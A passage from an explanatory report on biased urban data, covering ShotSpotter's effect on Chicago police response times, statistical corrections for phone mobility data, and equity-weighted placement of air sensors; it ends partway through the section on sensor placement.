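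As with 311 reports, response times measured from the call leave out the delay between the incident and the call. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe this delay as common. Researchers have tried to detect incidents earlier from social media and video, but these sources also cover some people and places better than others.

These allocation models don't show whether some groups are less likely to call an ambulance. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite evidence of bias against minority patients in how emergency services administer drugs, but that evidence concerns patients the services had already reached, so it doesn't show who fails to call. A planner could look for missing calls by comparing ambulance records with hospital records of patients who arrived by car or taxi.

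The reason people do not call also affects what a planner should do. Suppose the center of a town has 60 emergencies a week and residents call an ambulance for all of them, while the edge has 70 but residents call for only 50. A plan based on calls would station the town's only ambulance in the center, while a plan based on emergencies would station it at the edge. If residents of the edge drive to the hospital because ambulances are slow, moving the ambulance there could lead more of them to call. If they don't call because they fear the bill, moving it would do little for them and slow the response to the 60 calls from the center.

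## Field evidence from gunshot sensors and other deployed systems

Tests on past records cannot show what happens once a city acts on new data, because dispatchers, crews and residents may change what they do. Some evidence comes from Chicago, where researchers have studied how quickly police responded to emergencies both when police began receiving alerts from microphones that detect gunfire and when the alerts ended. Police expanded the network to more than half of the city in 2017 and 2018, one district at a time. The alerts stopped on September 23, 2024 (Type Investigations, 2024).

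### How an alert sends officers

ShotSpotter uses microphones on streetlights and buildings. When they pick up a bang, software estimates where it came from and whether it was a gunshot. A reviewer at the company checks the recording and sends the location to the police. Chicago's dispatchers gave every alert Priority 1, the same rank as a 911 call about an immediate threat to life. Officers had to search within 25 meters of the location for victims, witnesses and evidence.

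Chicago's gunshot microphones stood in 12 of its 22 police districts, on the South and West Sides. *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024) reports that these districts covered about 60 percent of the city's area and had about 80 percent of its fatal shootings. Their population was 68 percent non-white and 24 percent poor, compared with 50 percent and 18 percent citywide. The placement broadly followed gun violence. It also concentrated the microphones in poorer, less white districts, which is the opposite of the pattern for private air sensors in California.

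Supporters of gunshot sensors argue that they make up for under-reporting. Carr and Doleac found that only 12 percent of gunfire in Washington, DC, and Oakland led to a 911 call about gunshots. That figure treats ShotSpotter's detections as the true number of shootings, so false alarms would make residents seem less willing to call than they are. Piza, Hatten and colleagues (2023) found in *Gunshot Detection Technology Time Savings and Spatial Precision* that 42 percent of the alerts in Kansas City, Missouri, also drew a call from residents.

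The sensors miss some gunfire too. Chicago police counted 205 misses in 2023, a year with 43,503 alerts. But South Side Weekly found that the department emailed the company 575 times that year about gunfire the sensors had missed or put in the wrong place. Neither count can include gunfire that no sensor detected and nobody reported.

### Delays to other 911 calls

Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, studied how gunshot sensor alerts affected emergency calls unrelated to gunfire. After a district got sensors, dispatchers took 22 percent longer to send an officer, officers took 13 percent longer to arrive, and the chance of an arrest fell by 9 percent. For all Priority 1 calls, the 2024 draft reported a 23 percent increase in dispatch time and the same changes in arrival time and the chance of an arrest.

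Districts got their sensors at different times, which lets the study compare changes in districts with and without them. Suppose the average wait for an available officer rises from 4 to 6 minutes in a district that gets sensors, and from 4 to 5 minutes over the same period in districts without them. The wait in the first district would probably have risen by 1 minute anyway, so the estimated effect of the sensors is the other minute. This method, called difference-in-differences, allows districts to start with different response times, but it assumes that those times would have changed by the same amount without the sensors.

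In the draft, Topper and Ferrazares analyzed 3.6 million Priority 1 calls from 2016 to 2022, adjusting for district, date, hour and type of call. Dispatchers normally took an average of 4.7 minutes to send an officer, and the sensors added 64 seconds. Officers took an average of 12.9 minutes to arrive, and the sensors added 103 seconds. Arrests fell from about 2.5 to 2.3 per 100 calls.

Several patterns suggest that the alerts caused the delays by keeping officers busy. On days when a district had fewer officers than usual, the sensors added 138 seconds to arrival times, compared with 60 seconds on better-staffed days. The delay was close to zero between 7 a.m. and 3 p.m., when there were few alerts, and reached almost three minutes between 3 and 11 p.m. Within districts that already had sensors, each additional alert in a day was associated with an arrival delay of about 8 seconds.

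Response times in the two groups of districts had followed similar trends before the sensors arrived, which supports the method's main assumption. But most of the 12 districts also opened a police data center within a few months of getting sensors, and the centers' crime-forecasting software could have changed where officers patrolled. Topper and Ferrazares found slightly longer estimated delays after adjusting for the centers. When they left out the ten districts that never got sensors, the estimates still pointed to a delay but were too imprecise to be conclusive.

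The arrival figures are less reliable than the dispatch figures because officers failed to record about 45 percent of their arrival times, while dispatch times have no such gap. The share of missing arrival times also rose by about 4 percentage points after the sensors were installed. Topper and Ferrazares suspect that hurried officers didn't record when they arrived, in which case the true delay would be longer than their estimate.

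### Does the size of the delay make sense?

The 12 districts had about 70 alerts a day, or about six each. An average of 3.35 officers went to each alert and spent about 20 minutes there. Alerts therefore took up roughly 7 of the 1,300 or so officer-hours worked per district per day. It is surprising that half a percent of police time could delay dispatch by more than a fifth.

City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) raises a similar doubt. Chicago police received 30,000 to 50,000 Priority 1 calls a month, compared with 2,000 to 3,000 alerts in 2024 for which nobody had called 911.

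Part of the answer is probably that waits rise steeply once nearly every available officer is busy. If eight of the ten officers on call are busy, two more jobs delay nobody, but if all ten are busy, somebody has to wait. Alerts came mostly in the evening and at night, and many of the officers counted in the 1,300 hours may not have been free to answer calls. The 7 hours also leave out the drive to the scene.

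But at the study's figure of about 6 seconds of dispatch delay per alert, six alerts a day would explain only 37 of the 64 seconds. The rest could come from another change around the same time, or from effects that a constant figure per alert does not capture, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

### Why the delay stays where the sensors are

Chicago's dispatchers rarely send officers from outside the district where an emergency occurs, so gunshot-sensor alerts and 911 calls from the same neighborhoods compete for the same officers. Topper and Ferrazares found no clear delay in districts next to those with sensors. The estimated effect on arrival times there was 24 seconds, with a margin of error that included zero.

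Suppose districts A and B each have ten officers on duty. In one hour, each district has nine emergency calls and three bursts of gunfire that nobody reports, and every job takes one officer an hour. In B, which has no sensors, nine officers answer the calls and one is free. In A, sensors detect the gunfire and add three jobs, so ten officers have 12 jobs and two of the jobs have to wait. A person who calls 911 about a break-in may wait in A but not in B, although both districts have the same emergencies and staff.

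In most of the cases covered so far, neighborhoods lose out because a data source records too little about them. Here the records of gunfire became more complete, but the number of officers did not rise to match. A city with dense sensors can misallocate a service this way if it ranks newly recorded problems as highly as those residents report and does not add staff. The cause differs from the feedback loop in the patrol simulations because a microphone can detect a gunshot whether or not officers have visited the area.

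Whether the result is a misallocation depends on what officers achieve when they respond to alerts. In Topper and Ferrazares's data for 2019 to 2022, about 2.2 percent of alerts led to an arrest. Before the sensors were installed, 3.5 percent of 911 calls about guns in the same districts did. The number of gunshot victims did not clearly change. But police figures obtained by South Side Weekly show that between 2021 and early 2024, officers gave aid to gunshot victims 103 times after an alert with no 911 call. Some of those victims might otherwise have waited much longer for help, a benefit that arrest rates don't measure.

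Delays to other calls can also harm people who need medical help. Topper and Ferrazares estimate that police took 69 seconds longer to reach medical emergencies once a district had sensors. In Chicago, ambulance crews wait for the police if the scene may be dangerous. Topper and Ferrazares did not measure whether more patients died. They also compared districts rather than people, so their results do not show whether Black or poor callers within a district waited longer than others.

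### Faster response to gunfire

Most of the evidence in ShotSpotter's favor concerns detecting gunfire. In Kansas City, Piza and colleagues found that alerts came a median of 93 seconds and an average of 125 seconds before the first 911 call about the same incident. This comparison covers only the 2,946 alerts for incidents that residents also reported. The other 4,021 alerts had no matching call, so if the gunfire was real, the sensors gave the police information they would not otherwise have had.

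The same research group used GPS records from patrol cars to measure how quickly officers reached the scene. The table gives the average time in seconds.

| Incident | Kansas City, alert | Kansas City, 911 call | Chicago, alert | Chicago, 911 call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shots fired | 267 | 391 | 139 | 149 |
| Non-fatal shooting | 428 | 383 | 85 | 95 |
| Fatal shooting | 140 | 418 | 63 | 60 |

In Chicago, the GPS study found that police response times to gunshot-sensor alerts and 911 calls differed by 10 seconds or less. Police figures for 2018 to early 2024 show officers responding to alerts more than two minutes faster than to 911 calls. WBEZ (2024) reported that City Council members used those figures to argue for keeping the system. Eric Piza, who led the GPS study, told South Side Weekly that the discrepancy between the two sets of results probably arises because officers do not always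 log their arrival accurately.

Another reason is that the two measures start at different points. Piza and colleagues started timing when a patrol car came within 500 meters of the scene, so their figures leave out the wait for an available officer and most of the drive. A system could save two minutes before that point and only ten seconds after it. The GPS study therefore neither refutes nor confirms the police figures.

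Evidence from other cities also mostly points to faster responses. Piza and colleagues cite an Urban Institute evaluation, which found that responses to alerts were between 14 and 28 percent faster in Denver, Milwaukee and Richmond, California. In St. Louis, an early study found an improvement, but a later one found no significant difference. Recorded shots-fired incidents there had risen by 80 percent, and the extra work may have canceled out the time saved.

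All of this is compatible with the delays in Chicago. If alerts go to the front of the queue, officers can reach gunfire sooner but take longer to reach everyone else.

Faster arrival has not clearly led to fewer shootings or more solved cases. In *I studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City* (2024), Piza reports that police in both cities recovered more guns but did not solve a larger share of shootings, and that gun violence did not fall. The manufacturer cites a more favorable estimate from the University of Chicago Crime Lab, published as a newspaper op-ed. The Crime Lab compared shootings on either side of district boundaries and found that victims were about 4 percentage points less likely to die where there were sensors, which would mean about 85 lives saved a year. It put the chance that this effect was real at only about three in four.

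Piza's research also includes a rare result by race: officers made stops and arrests about as often after an alert as after a 911 call about gunfire, and in most instances this held across racial groups. But Topper and Ferrazares found that the sensors doubled the number of gunfire reports officers had to answer. If each response is as likely as before to end in a stop, twice as many responses mean more stops in the districts with sensors, whose residents are disproportionately Black and Latino.

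### After the shutdown

If alerts had been delaying responses to other calls, response times should have improved once the alerts ended. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*, a website published in May 2026, reports that in areas that used to have sensors, police responded 4.2 minutes faster to Priority 1 calls unrelated to gunshots. Mayor Brandon Johnson cited the analysis to support his decision to end the contract.

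SoundThinking, the manufacturer, replied in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, signed by its chief executive, Ralph Clark. The company has a financial interest, because Chicago was considering a new contract for gunshot detection. Its main objection is that the 4.2-minute figure compares the six months before the shutdown, mostly spring and summer, with the six months after it, mostly fall and winter. Police get fewer emergency calls in cold weather, so response times could have improved even if the sensors had stayed on.

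This objection is correct, and City Journal, published by the conservative think tank the Manhattan Institute, raised it independently. Areas without sensors also improved by about two minutes over the same months, so at most half of the 4.2 minutes could be due to the shutdown. Even that half is uncertain, because the areas with sensors have more crime and may slow down more in summer.

SoundThinking also says that comparing the same months in different years would have shown almost no effect. The project's website now includes such a comparison, apparently added after the criticism, and the result is not close to zero.

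| Comparison | Areas that had sensors | Other areas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before and after the shutdown | 4.22 minutes faster | 2.04 minutes faster | 2.18 minutes |
| January–September 2024 and 2025 | 2.36 minutes faster | 1.10 minutes faster | 1.26 minutes |

The second difference, 76 seconds, is in the same range as the 103 seconds that Topper and Ferrazares estimated when the sensors arrived. SoundThinking's published monthly figures do not fit a simple seasonal explanation, because the areas with sensors were slower than the others in May and June 2024 but not in July or August, when a summer effect should have been strong. The figures do not fit the project's explanation neatly either, since the largest improvement came only in December, more than two months after the alerts stopped.

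The same-season comparison still has serious weaknesses. Violent crime fell in Chicago and across the United States in this period. If emergency calls fell most in the areas with the most crime, response times there would have improved most even with the sensors on. The website gives no margins of error, and its methodology file is blank, according to SoundThinking.

SoundThinking's complaint that the analysis leaves out gunshot calls is weaker. Leaving them out makes sense for testing whether alerts delayed responses to other emergencies, and Topper and Ferrazares did the same in their published results. But it means the website cannot show whether gunshot victims now wait longer. Rob Vargas, the sociologist who leads the project, told WTTW News that police data did not always separate alerts from 911 calls about gunfire (*CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides*,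 2026).

Vargas told WTTW that ShotSpotter had clearly wasted officers' time, but he was more cautious at a City Council hearing the following month. "I'm not telling you that turning ShotSpotter off produced these numbers," he said, according to WBBM Newsradio's *ShotSpotter study author breaks down data for City Council*. His analysis supports only the second statement. The shutdown results are consistent with the rollout study, but they would be weak evidence on their own.

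### Missing arrival times and a citywide replacement

Every comparison based on arrival times in Chicago also depends on how often officers record them. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found in *CPD 911 Response Time Data Collection and Reporting Follow up* (2026) that officers recorded arrival times for 49.0 percent of dispatched calls in 2022 and 59.6 percent in 2025. If officers in one area began recording more of their slow arrivals, that area's average response time would rise without any change in service.

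These gaps had already hindered an attempt to find out whether the police treated neighborhoods fairly. In 2011, a neighborhood association and the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois sued the city, alleging that it discriminated in how it deployed officers to 911 calls. The response data they obtained were incomplete. Under a 2021 settlement, the city agreed to try to record arrival times for at least 70 percent of calls within a year and 80 percent within three, and it has met neither target. The police planned to introduce a dispatch system in fall 2026 that records arrivals automatically.

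Sensors also explain only part of the difference in response times between districts. The Inspector General cites a staffing study of 2024 calls. In that study, the median response time for the most urgent calls was 7.8 minutes in Englewood and 18.8 minutes in South Chicago, though both districts had sensors for most of that year.

WTTW reports that the city has since asked for a replacement system that covers all of Chicago and sends alerts within 60 seconds with 95 percent accuracy. Citywide coverage would end the difference between districts with and without sensors, but the delays would continue because alerts would still take up officers' time, and most would probably still come from the South and West Sides. Topper and Ferrazares calculate that avoiding the arrival delays would take 36 percent more officers. That figure is hard to reconcile with the small share of police time that alerts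 used, so it is better read as a sign that staffing matters than as a hiring target.

### Street Bump and phone data in Haiti

Boston's Street Bump app is a well-known example of a feared but undocumented bias. The app, released in 2012, used the motion sensor in a volunteer's phone to detect jolts during a drive and sent their locations to the city. In *The Hidden Biases in Big Data* (2013), the researcher Kate Crawford warned that poorer and older people were less likely to own smartphones, so the app could miss bad roads in their neighborhoods. Her argument was about coverage, and she did not report that any neighborhood had lost repairs.

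A 2014 White House report, *Big Data: Seizing Opportunities, Preserving Values*, states that Boston had recognized the problem before the launch. The city first gave the app to its road inspectors, who worked in all neighborhoods, and later added data from the public. That should have reduced the bias, but the report does not show that it did, because it does not compare road repairs by income or race.

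In *Improved Response to Disasters and Outbreaks*, Bengtsson and colleagues (2011) used location data from 1.9 million SIM cards on Haiti's largest mobile network to track movements after the January 2010 earthquake. They estimated that about 630,000 people had left Port-au-Prince within 19 days. The estimated destinations closely matched the results of a later United Nations household survey. During the cholera outbreak that began in October 2010, the researchers produced reports on movements out of the affected area within 12 hours of receiving the data.

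The match with the survey supports the estimates of where people went. The study did not measure whether aid reached them sooner or whether people without phones received less of it.

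## Trials of statistical corrections for phone location data

An analyst who knows that phone data under-record a group can give more weight to the members the data do include. The simplest method is poststratification, which reweights a sample so that its groups have the same shares as in the population:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

Suppose a city has 10,000 adults, of whom 3,000 are 65 or over. An app records 1,000 of the adults, of whom only 100 are 65 or over.

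| | Under 65 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sample | 90% | 10% |
| Share of population | 70% | 30% |
| Weight | 0.78 | 3 |
| Recorded trips per person per day | 4 | 2 |

Without weights, the estimated average is (0.9 × 4) + (0.1 × 2) = 3.8 trips a day. With weights, it is (0.7 × 4) + (0.3 × 2) = 3.4.

### The assumption behind the weights

The corrected figure is right only if the recorded members of each group travel like the unrecorded ones. If older adults without the app go out less, so that older adults as a whole average 1 trip a day instead of 2, the true city average is (0.7 × 4) + (0.3 × 1) = 3.1. Weighting then removes only 0.4 of the 0.7-trip error.

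Weighting can also make an estimate worse. If older adults without the app travel more than those with it, and older adults as a whole average 3.5 trips, the city's true average is 3.85. The unweighted estimate of 3.8 is close to that, but weighting lowers it to 3.4. The app's data are identical in all these cases, so an analyst cannot tell from them which case is true.

Weighting phone data by region and demographics assumes that phone users move as much as similar people without phones, which is often untrue. Hosner and colleagues found that the phone users they surveyed generally moved more than people without phones, even after adjusting for these characteristics, so weighting by them would still overstate mobility. Flowminder's *Using survey data to correct for representation biases in mobility indicators* argues that analysts need to model operators' data jointly with other sources,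 such as surveys.

Weights also make estimates less precise. In the example, each recorded older adult stands for 30 people and each younger one for about 8, so one older person's unusual day has a large effect on the result. By a standard formula, the 1,000 weighted records are about as informative as 690 unweighted ones. The problem grows when an analyst divides the sample by age, income, gender and district, because many of the groups then contain only a few people.

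### Multilevel regression in Santiago

Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), a method used in opinion polling, handles small groups by modeling each group's average before weighting it. In *Correcting socioeconomic bias in mobile phone mobility estimates using multilevel regression*, Leo Ferres and Laetitia Gauvin applied MRP to voice-call records from one of Chile's three large operators for May to July 2016. They estimated the radius of gyration, which measures how far a person's recorded locations typically lie from the center of those locations.

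A few people travel very far, so the model predicts the logarithm of the radius:

average log radius = baseline + income group + gender + (income group × gender) + weekday or weekend + month + commune

A commune is one of the 47 municipalities in the Santiago region. If a commune has many users in the data, its estimate depends mostly on them. If it has few, the model pulls its estimate toward the regional pattern, so unusual users cannot distort it much.

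The weights are census counts. For each combination of district, income group and gender, the number of residents is

residents = residents of the district × income group's share of the district × gender's share of the commune

If a district has 20,000 people, 30 percent of them are in a given income group, and the commune is 52 percent female, the weight for women in that group is 3,120. The study has 3,282 such cells, covering 6.2 million people. It multiplies each cell's predicted radius by its number of residents, adds up the results and divides by the total population.

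| Income group | Share of users | Share of residents | Raw average radius | MRP estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC1 (richest) | 14.4% | 31.1% | 27.4 km | 20.2 km |
| C2 | 23.1% | 15.7% | 25.2 km | 21.9 km |
| C3 | 26.7% | 25.0% | 24.0 km | 21.5 km |
| D | 30.0% | 23.6% | 23.1 km | 19.6 km |
| E (poorest) | 5.7% | 4.6% | 21.5 km | 14.4 km |
| All | | | 24.24 km | 20.23 km |

### Why the Santiago estimate fell

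The overall estimate fell by 17 percent, but a change in the income groups' shares cannot explain the drop. The richest group has the largest raw radius and less than half its proper share of users, so giving it more weight should raise the average. Applying the census shares to the raw group averages gives 24.9 kilometers, slightly above the original figure. No set of income weights could bring the average below 21.5 kilometers, the raw figure for the poorest group.

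The comparison mixes two kinds of average. Suppose one person has a radius of 10 kilometers and another has a radius of 40. Their ordinary average is 25 kilometers. If an analyst instead averages the logarithms and converts the result back, the answer is √(10 × 40) = 20 kilometers, because logarithms reduce the influence of large values. The second average is a fifth lower, although the people and their weights are the same.

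The raw Santiago figure is an ordinary average, while the MRP figure comes from average logarithms. Ferres and Gauvin acknowledge that the drop combines this conversion with the demographic correction. Part of the drop within each income group could still be a real correction, for example if the data over-represent people in outlying communes. But the estimate also fell in 46 of the 47 communes, which suggests that the conversion caused much of the drop. Isolating the demographic correction would require converting the raw data in the same way. Without that comparison, its size and direction are unknown.

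This also weakens the case for the study's geography-only version, which is meant for operators that do not know their customers' incomes. It omits income and gender and predicts the radius from the commune, the month and the type of day. Its estimate was 19.40 kilometers, close to the full model's 20.23, but both versions include the same conversion, which would lower both estimates even if geography corrected nothing. For the poorest group, the geography-only estimate was 18.2 kilometers, compared with 14.4 from the full model, so it changed the estimate only about half as much.

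Ferres and Gauvin tested the full model by hiding a fifth of the communes at a time and predicting the radius of users there. Predictions for individual cells were typically off by a factor of about two, and the ranges that should have contained 94 percent of the hidden values contained 43 percent. They argue that the model is more reliable for larger groups, which it is meant to estimate. The hidden users were also customers of the same operator who averaged at least one call a day, so the test cannot show how far other residents traveled.

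### Matching daily behavior as well as demographics

A phone sample can have the right mix of ages and incomes but the wrong mix of activities. *Behavioral calibration of mobile-phone GPS data for population-representative analyses* (Girardini, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that in Phoenix, days combining work with other stops made up 13 percent of days in the phone data but 23 percent in a representative survey. The paper's method, BePop, adds a second weight to correct for this difference.

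They used GPS data from about 760,000 people in Phoenix, Boston and New York in January and February 2020. They split one day per person into 48 half-hours and labeled each as home, work, another known place or unspecified. They did the same for about 13,600 respondents to the American Time Use Survey, who report where they were over 24 hours. An algorithm then sorted the survey days into four types:

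- at home all day
- a working day
- work combined with other stops
- mostly at home, with some time elsewhere

Each phone user received the type that best matched their day. The final weight is

w = (N / M) × u × v

N is the number of residents, and M is the number of phone users. The factor u is the poststratification weight for the user's age and income group. The factor v is the share of a given type of day in that group's survey data, divided by its share in the group's phone data.

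In the city from the opening example, N / M is 10, and u is 3 for older adults. If half of the recorded older adults stayed home all day but the share in the survey is 60 percent, then v is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 for those who stayed home and 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 for the others, which gives weights of 36 and 24. The 100 recorded older adults still represent 3,000 people, but the estimated number who stayed home rises from 1,500 to 1,800.

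The table shows how much BePop reduced the mismatch between the phone data and the survey. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

| Quantity | Reduction in mismatch | Used to define the types of day? |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent in each kind of place | 14.8% | Yes |
| Structure of the day, such as how many kinds of place a person visits | 13.7% | Yes |
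| Transitions, such as from home to work | 0.7% | Yes |
| Average of these three | 9.7% | Yes |
| Overall shape of the day's movements | 17.0% | No |

The improvement in transitions is smaller than its margin of error of 2.2 points, so it may be zero. That matters for transport planning, which depends more on movements between places than on hours spent in them. The last result is the strongest because BePop was not fitted to the shape of the day, such as a loop through four places. It is still only a partial test, since it compares the same phone users with the same survey. After the correction, 83 percent of the original mismatch in the shape of the day remained.

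Weighting by age and income alone left the mismatch almost unchanged. Girardini and colleagues attribute this partly to how they assigned age and income to each person. They knew neither, so they drew both at random from census figures for the person's home area. A 30-year-old's movements could therefore be labeled as those of someone over 67. The weighted sample had the right proportion of people labeled as old, but it did not behave any more like the population.

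BePop also gives zero weight to 16 to 21 percent of users because their days do not clearly match any type. Most of these days have long gaps and little time at home, which suggests poor data. But the rule could also remove people with unusual routines, and Girardini and colleagues' software has an option to keep them.

The weights changed other estimates considerably. Before the pandemic lockdowns, they lowered the average radius of gyration by 7 percent in Boston and 14 percent in New York. They raised the number of times people were near each other at business locations by 4 percent in Boston and 24 percent in New York. The study has no independent measurement of either quantity, so it cannot show whether the corrected figures are more accurate.

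A related method reweights phone data by time to correct for phones that record some times of day better than others. Sanchez, Gibbs and colleagues (2026) propose it in *Correcting temporal bias in mobility data using time-use surveys*, where they used the same survey to check a measure of economic segregation in 11 US cities.

### Scaling commutes to match the population

The University of Liverpool's *DEBIAS* project, led by Francisco Rowe and Carmen Cabrera, uses commuting figures from the 2021 UK census as a more independent benchmark. It develops correction factors for the number of trips between places. In June, Rowe (2026) announced a test version of the project's software in *First beta version of debiasR now available*.

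The simplest of its six methods divides residents by recorded users. If a district's coverage is 5 percent, each recorded trip counts as 20. An analyst can use coverage where the trip starts, where it ends, or a combination of the two:

corrected trips = recorded trips × √(weight of origin × weight of destination)

Other methods need more information. Raking repeatedly rescales the whole table of trips until the totals leaving and entering each district match known figures. A regression can instead find one multiplier for every route. The most complex method is a Bayesian model that estimates the true number of trips from coverage, distance and the character of each district.

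DEBIAS illustrates the methods with commuters from the East Riding of Yorkshire, a largely rural district in northern England. In this example, the coverage method uses only the origin's weight.

| Estimate of commuters | Within the East Riding | To Leicester | To Bristol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded in the phone data | 2,403 | 1 | 2 |
| Scaled by coverage | 53,758 | 22 | 45 |
| Raking | 52,864 | 26 | 57 |
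| One multiplier for all routes | 69,441 | 29 | 58 |
| Bayesian model, simplest version | 82,290 | 506 | 462 |
| Census | 57,155 | 10 | 3 |

The coverage method estimates the main flow closely without using census commuting figures. Raking and the single multiplier do use those figures, so their results are a weaker test. The Bayesian model doesn't use them, but it greatly overestimates the flows on the two long routes. Three routes are too few to rank the methods, but they show that a more complex correction is not necessarily more accurate.

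A larger test by DEBIAS covered all 625 combinations of 25 districts, with weights based on coverage at both ends of each trip. The average error fell from 3,555 commuters to 300, while the median error rose from 13 to 100. The average depends mainly on the large flows within districts, which the weights corrected well. Most routes between districts have few commuters, and on those routes the weighting can turn a single recorded device into dozens of people.

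Much of the fall in the average error reflects the change from counting devices to counting people, which any reasonable multiplier would achieve. The totals for each district are better evidence that differences in coverage matter. The correction raised the correlation between recorded and actual commuters starting from each district, including those who worked there, from 0.90 to 1.000, which multiplying every district's count by the same number could not have done.

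The weights did not improve estimates of how each district's commuters were split between destinations. They would therefore help a planner decide how many buses a district needs, but not where to send them.

### When weights add more noise than they remove

*BiasBuster* (Zeighami and Shahabi, 2024) tested weighting on GPS records from Houston, Chicago, San Francisco, Tulsa and Fargo for December 2019, treating everyone in them as the whole population. The study drew a small sample that over- and under-recorded neighborhoods in the same way as the original data, then tried to recover the full results for each census tract.

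Weighting each user by the coverage of their home tract made counts more accurate. The average error in the number of visits to a tract fell from 70 to 46 percent in Houston and from 279 to 63 percent in San Francisco. But averages did not improve. In Chicago, the error in the average length of a visit was 49 percent without weights and 50 percent with them.

The difference arises because people make fairly similar numbers of visits to a given neighborhood but stay for very different lengths of time, perhaps five minutes for one person and five hours for another. If a tract's sample contains only a few visits, one with a large weight can determine the average. The weights remove a systematic error but add a random one that can be just as large.

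BiasBuster uses a neural network to reduce the random error. The network learns to predict each tract's result from its population, income and mix of places, such as restaurants and gas stations. Data from similar tracts with more data can then improve the estimate for a tract with little. The initial estimates used for training contain errors, so Zeighami and Shahabi stop the training before the network starts to reproduce those errors.

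The error in the average length of a visit fell to 22 percent in Chicago and from 41 to 20 percent in Houston. The network had a smaller advantage over simple weighting when estimating the number of visits, and no advantage in Fargo. Its errors in the number of visits were still between 41 and 59 percent.

These tests favor the corrections because the sample was random within each neighborhood, which made recorded people similar to their unrecorded neighbors. The corrections assume this similarity, and it was missing in the example of older adults. Anyone missing from the original data was also missing from the "true" results. But the tests also made the task harder than usual, because the Houston sample contained only about 4 percent of the 94,355 people in the original data. Random error was therefore probably much larger than with the full dataset.

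### What weights cannot correct

If the app in the opening example had recorded no older adults, their weight would be 30 percent divided by zero, which is undefined. An analyst could merge them with another group or use a model to guess how they travel, but either choice replaces missing data with an assumption. Weighting also cannot recover trips that no phone recorded. If a district's weight is 20 and phones recorded no trips to the hospital at five in the morning, the corrected number of trips is 20 × 0 = 0.

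Weights based on coverage also do not correct data-generation bias. Giving a weight of 30 to a night cleaner who never calls on the way to work adds 30 residents to the district but no night trips. Ferres and Gauvin note that their correction does not address this bias.

A correction can mislead if its group labels are wrong, even when the group shares match perfectly. In Santiago, the operator classified users by salary information, while the census shares came from an index of social and material conditions. By these labels, coverage was 2.2 percent for the richest group and 5.8 percent for the poorest. But Ferres and Gauvin found lower coverage in districts where more residents belonged to lower-income groups. One possible explanation is that the two systems put the same people in different groups, so some of the apparently missing rich residents may be in the data under another label.

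A correction developed for one city or dataset may not work for another. The two Mexican sources in *One country, multiple portraits*, for example, would need different weights. BePop's corrected data matched the survey less closely in New York than in Phoenix and Boston, and Girardini and colleagues suggest that New York may need different settings.

Benchmarks also go out of date. DEBIAS warns that census commuting figures, which governments usually collect every five or ten years, can mislead analysts who use them to correct data from a crisis. BePop's survey responses came from 2004 to 2019. When Girardini and colleagues tested the weights on the months after the first pandemic lockdowns, they found no clear improvement in any of the three cities. The test was too weak to rule out an improvement, because the new survey sample had only 51 people in Phoenix and 49 in Boston.

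Phone data can change even faster. An analyst who kept using the same weights after SafeGraph's coverage dropped in mid-2022 would have missed almost two-thirds of trips. Updating the weights with current device counts would fix that error, but it would not show whether the remaining users traveled differently from those who had dropped out of the data.

### Better estimates or better services?

These studies compared estimates with a census, a survey or withheld phone data. None measured whether a correction improved a service, or even simulated how one would be allocated.

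Suppose a transport agency used the DEBIAS figures to divide 100 buses between Leeds and Bradford in proportion to their commuters. Bradford would get roughly 32 buses based on the raw phone data, 39 based on the corrected data and 40 based on the census. The correction would fix almost all of the error, but this example covers only two of the 25 districts and assumes that the agency follows the data exactly.

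The same correction could lead to a worse decision elsewhere. If the agency ran a direct coach on every route with at least 40 commuters, it would run one between the East Riding and Bristol, where the correction raises two recorded devices to 45 people but the census counted only 3 commuters. Using the raw data, the agency would correctly leave out that coach, but it would also miss any route where 500 commuters produced only 20 records. Whether the correction helps overall depends on how many routes of each kind there are, which can't be determined from an average error.

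A correction can also make a citywide figure more accurate without changing how a city divides its services. BePop matches its weights to a whole metropolitan area, so it can correct the share of older people in Phoenix while still undercounting them in particular neighborhoods.

Researchers could use North Carolina voter rolls to test directly how a correction changes allocations. Repeating Coston and colleagues' mask calculation with weighted data would show how much the correction reduces the mask shortfall at polling places where voters are older and less likely to be white, and whether it creates new shortfalls elsewhere.

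## Studies of better sensor placement, inspection and audit rules

Reweighting cannot recover a trip that no phone recorded or a pothole that nobody reported. To address these gaps, a city has to collect different data or change how it responds to the data it has. It can move sensors, change where or in what order it inspects, and check whether the service reaches the people who need it.

### How an algorithm places sensors

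A placement algorithm takes a list of candidate sites, a distance within which a sensor counts as covering someone, a weight for each group of residents, and the number of sensors the city can afford. It then searches for the set of sites with the highest weighted total of people covered.

Suppose a town can afford two air sensors and has four candidate sites. Each resident lives within range of exactly one site.

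| Site | Older residents in range | Children in range |
|---|---|---|
| North 1 | 300 | 50 |
| North 2 | 300 | 50 |
| South 1 | 50 | 300 |
| South 2 | 50 | 300 |

Two sensors in the north cover 86 percent of older residents and 14 percent of children. One sensor in the north and one in the south cover half of each group, and no pair of sites covers more than half of both groups.

If the groups have equal weight, every pair of sites scores 700, so an even split scores no better than a lopsided one. If older residents get 10 percent more weight, the two northern sites score highest, at 760, and most children are not covered. A small change in the weights can therefore shift the whole network toward one group. The town could prevent this by requiring a minimum share for each group, but only more sensors would cover both groups well.

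### Trade-offs in Newcastle

Robinson, Franklin and Roberts (2022), in *Optimizing for Equity*, applied this kind of algorithm to air sensors in Newcastle, England. Their candidate sites were the population centers of 910 small census areas, which typically contain about 125 households. Instead of using a cutoff, they let coverage fade with distance:

coverage of an area = e^(−distance to nearest sensor / 500 meters)

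An area with a sensor scores 1, an area 500 meters from one scores 0.37, and an area a kilometer away scores 0.14. A group's coverage is the average of these scores, weighted by how many of its members are in each area, so coverage of 53 percent doesn't mean that 53 percent of the group live near a sensor.

Testing every combination of sites would take too long, so the researchers used a "greedy" algorithm. It places sensors one at a time, each where it adds the most coverage, without moving those already placed. In theory, this method always achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible coverage.

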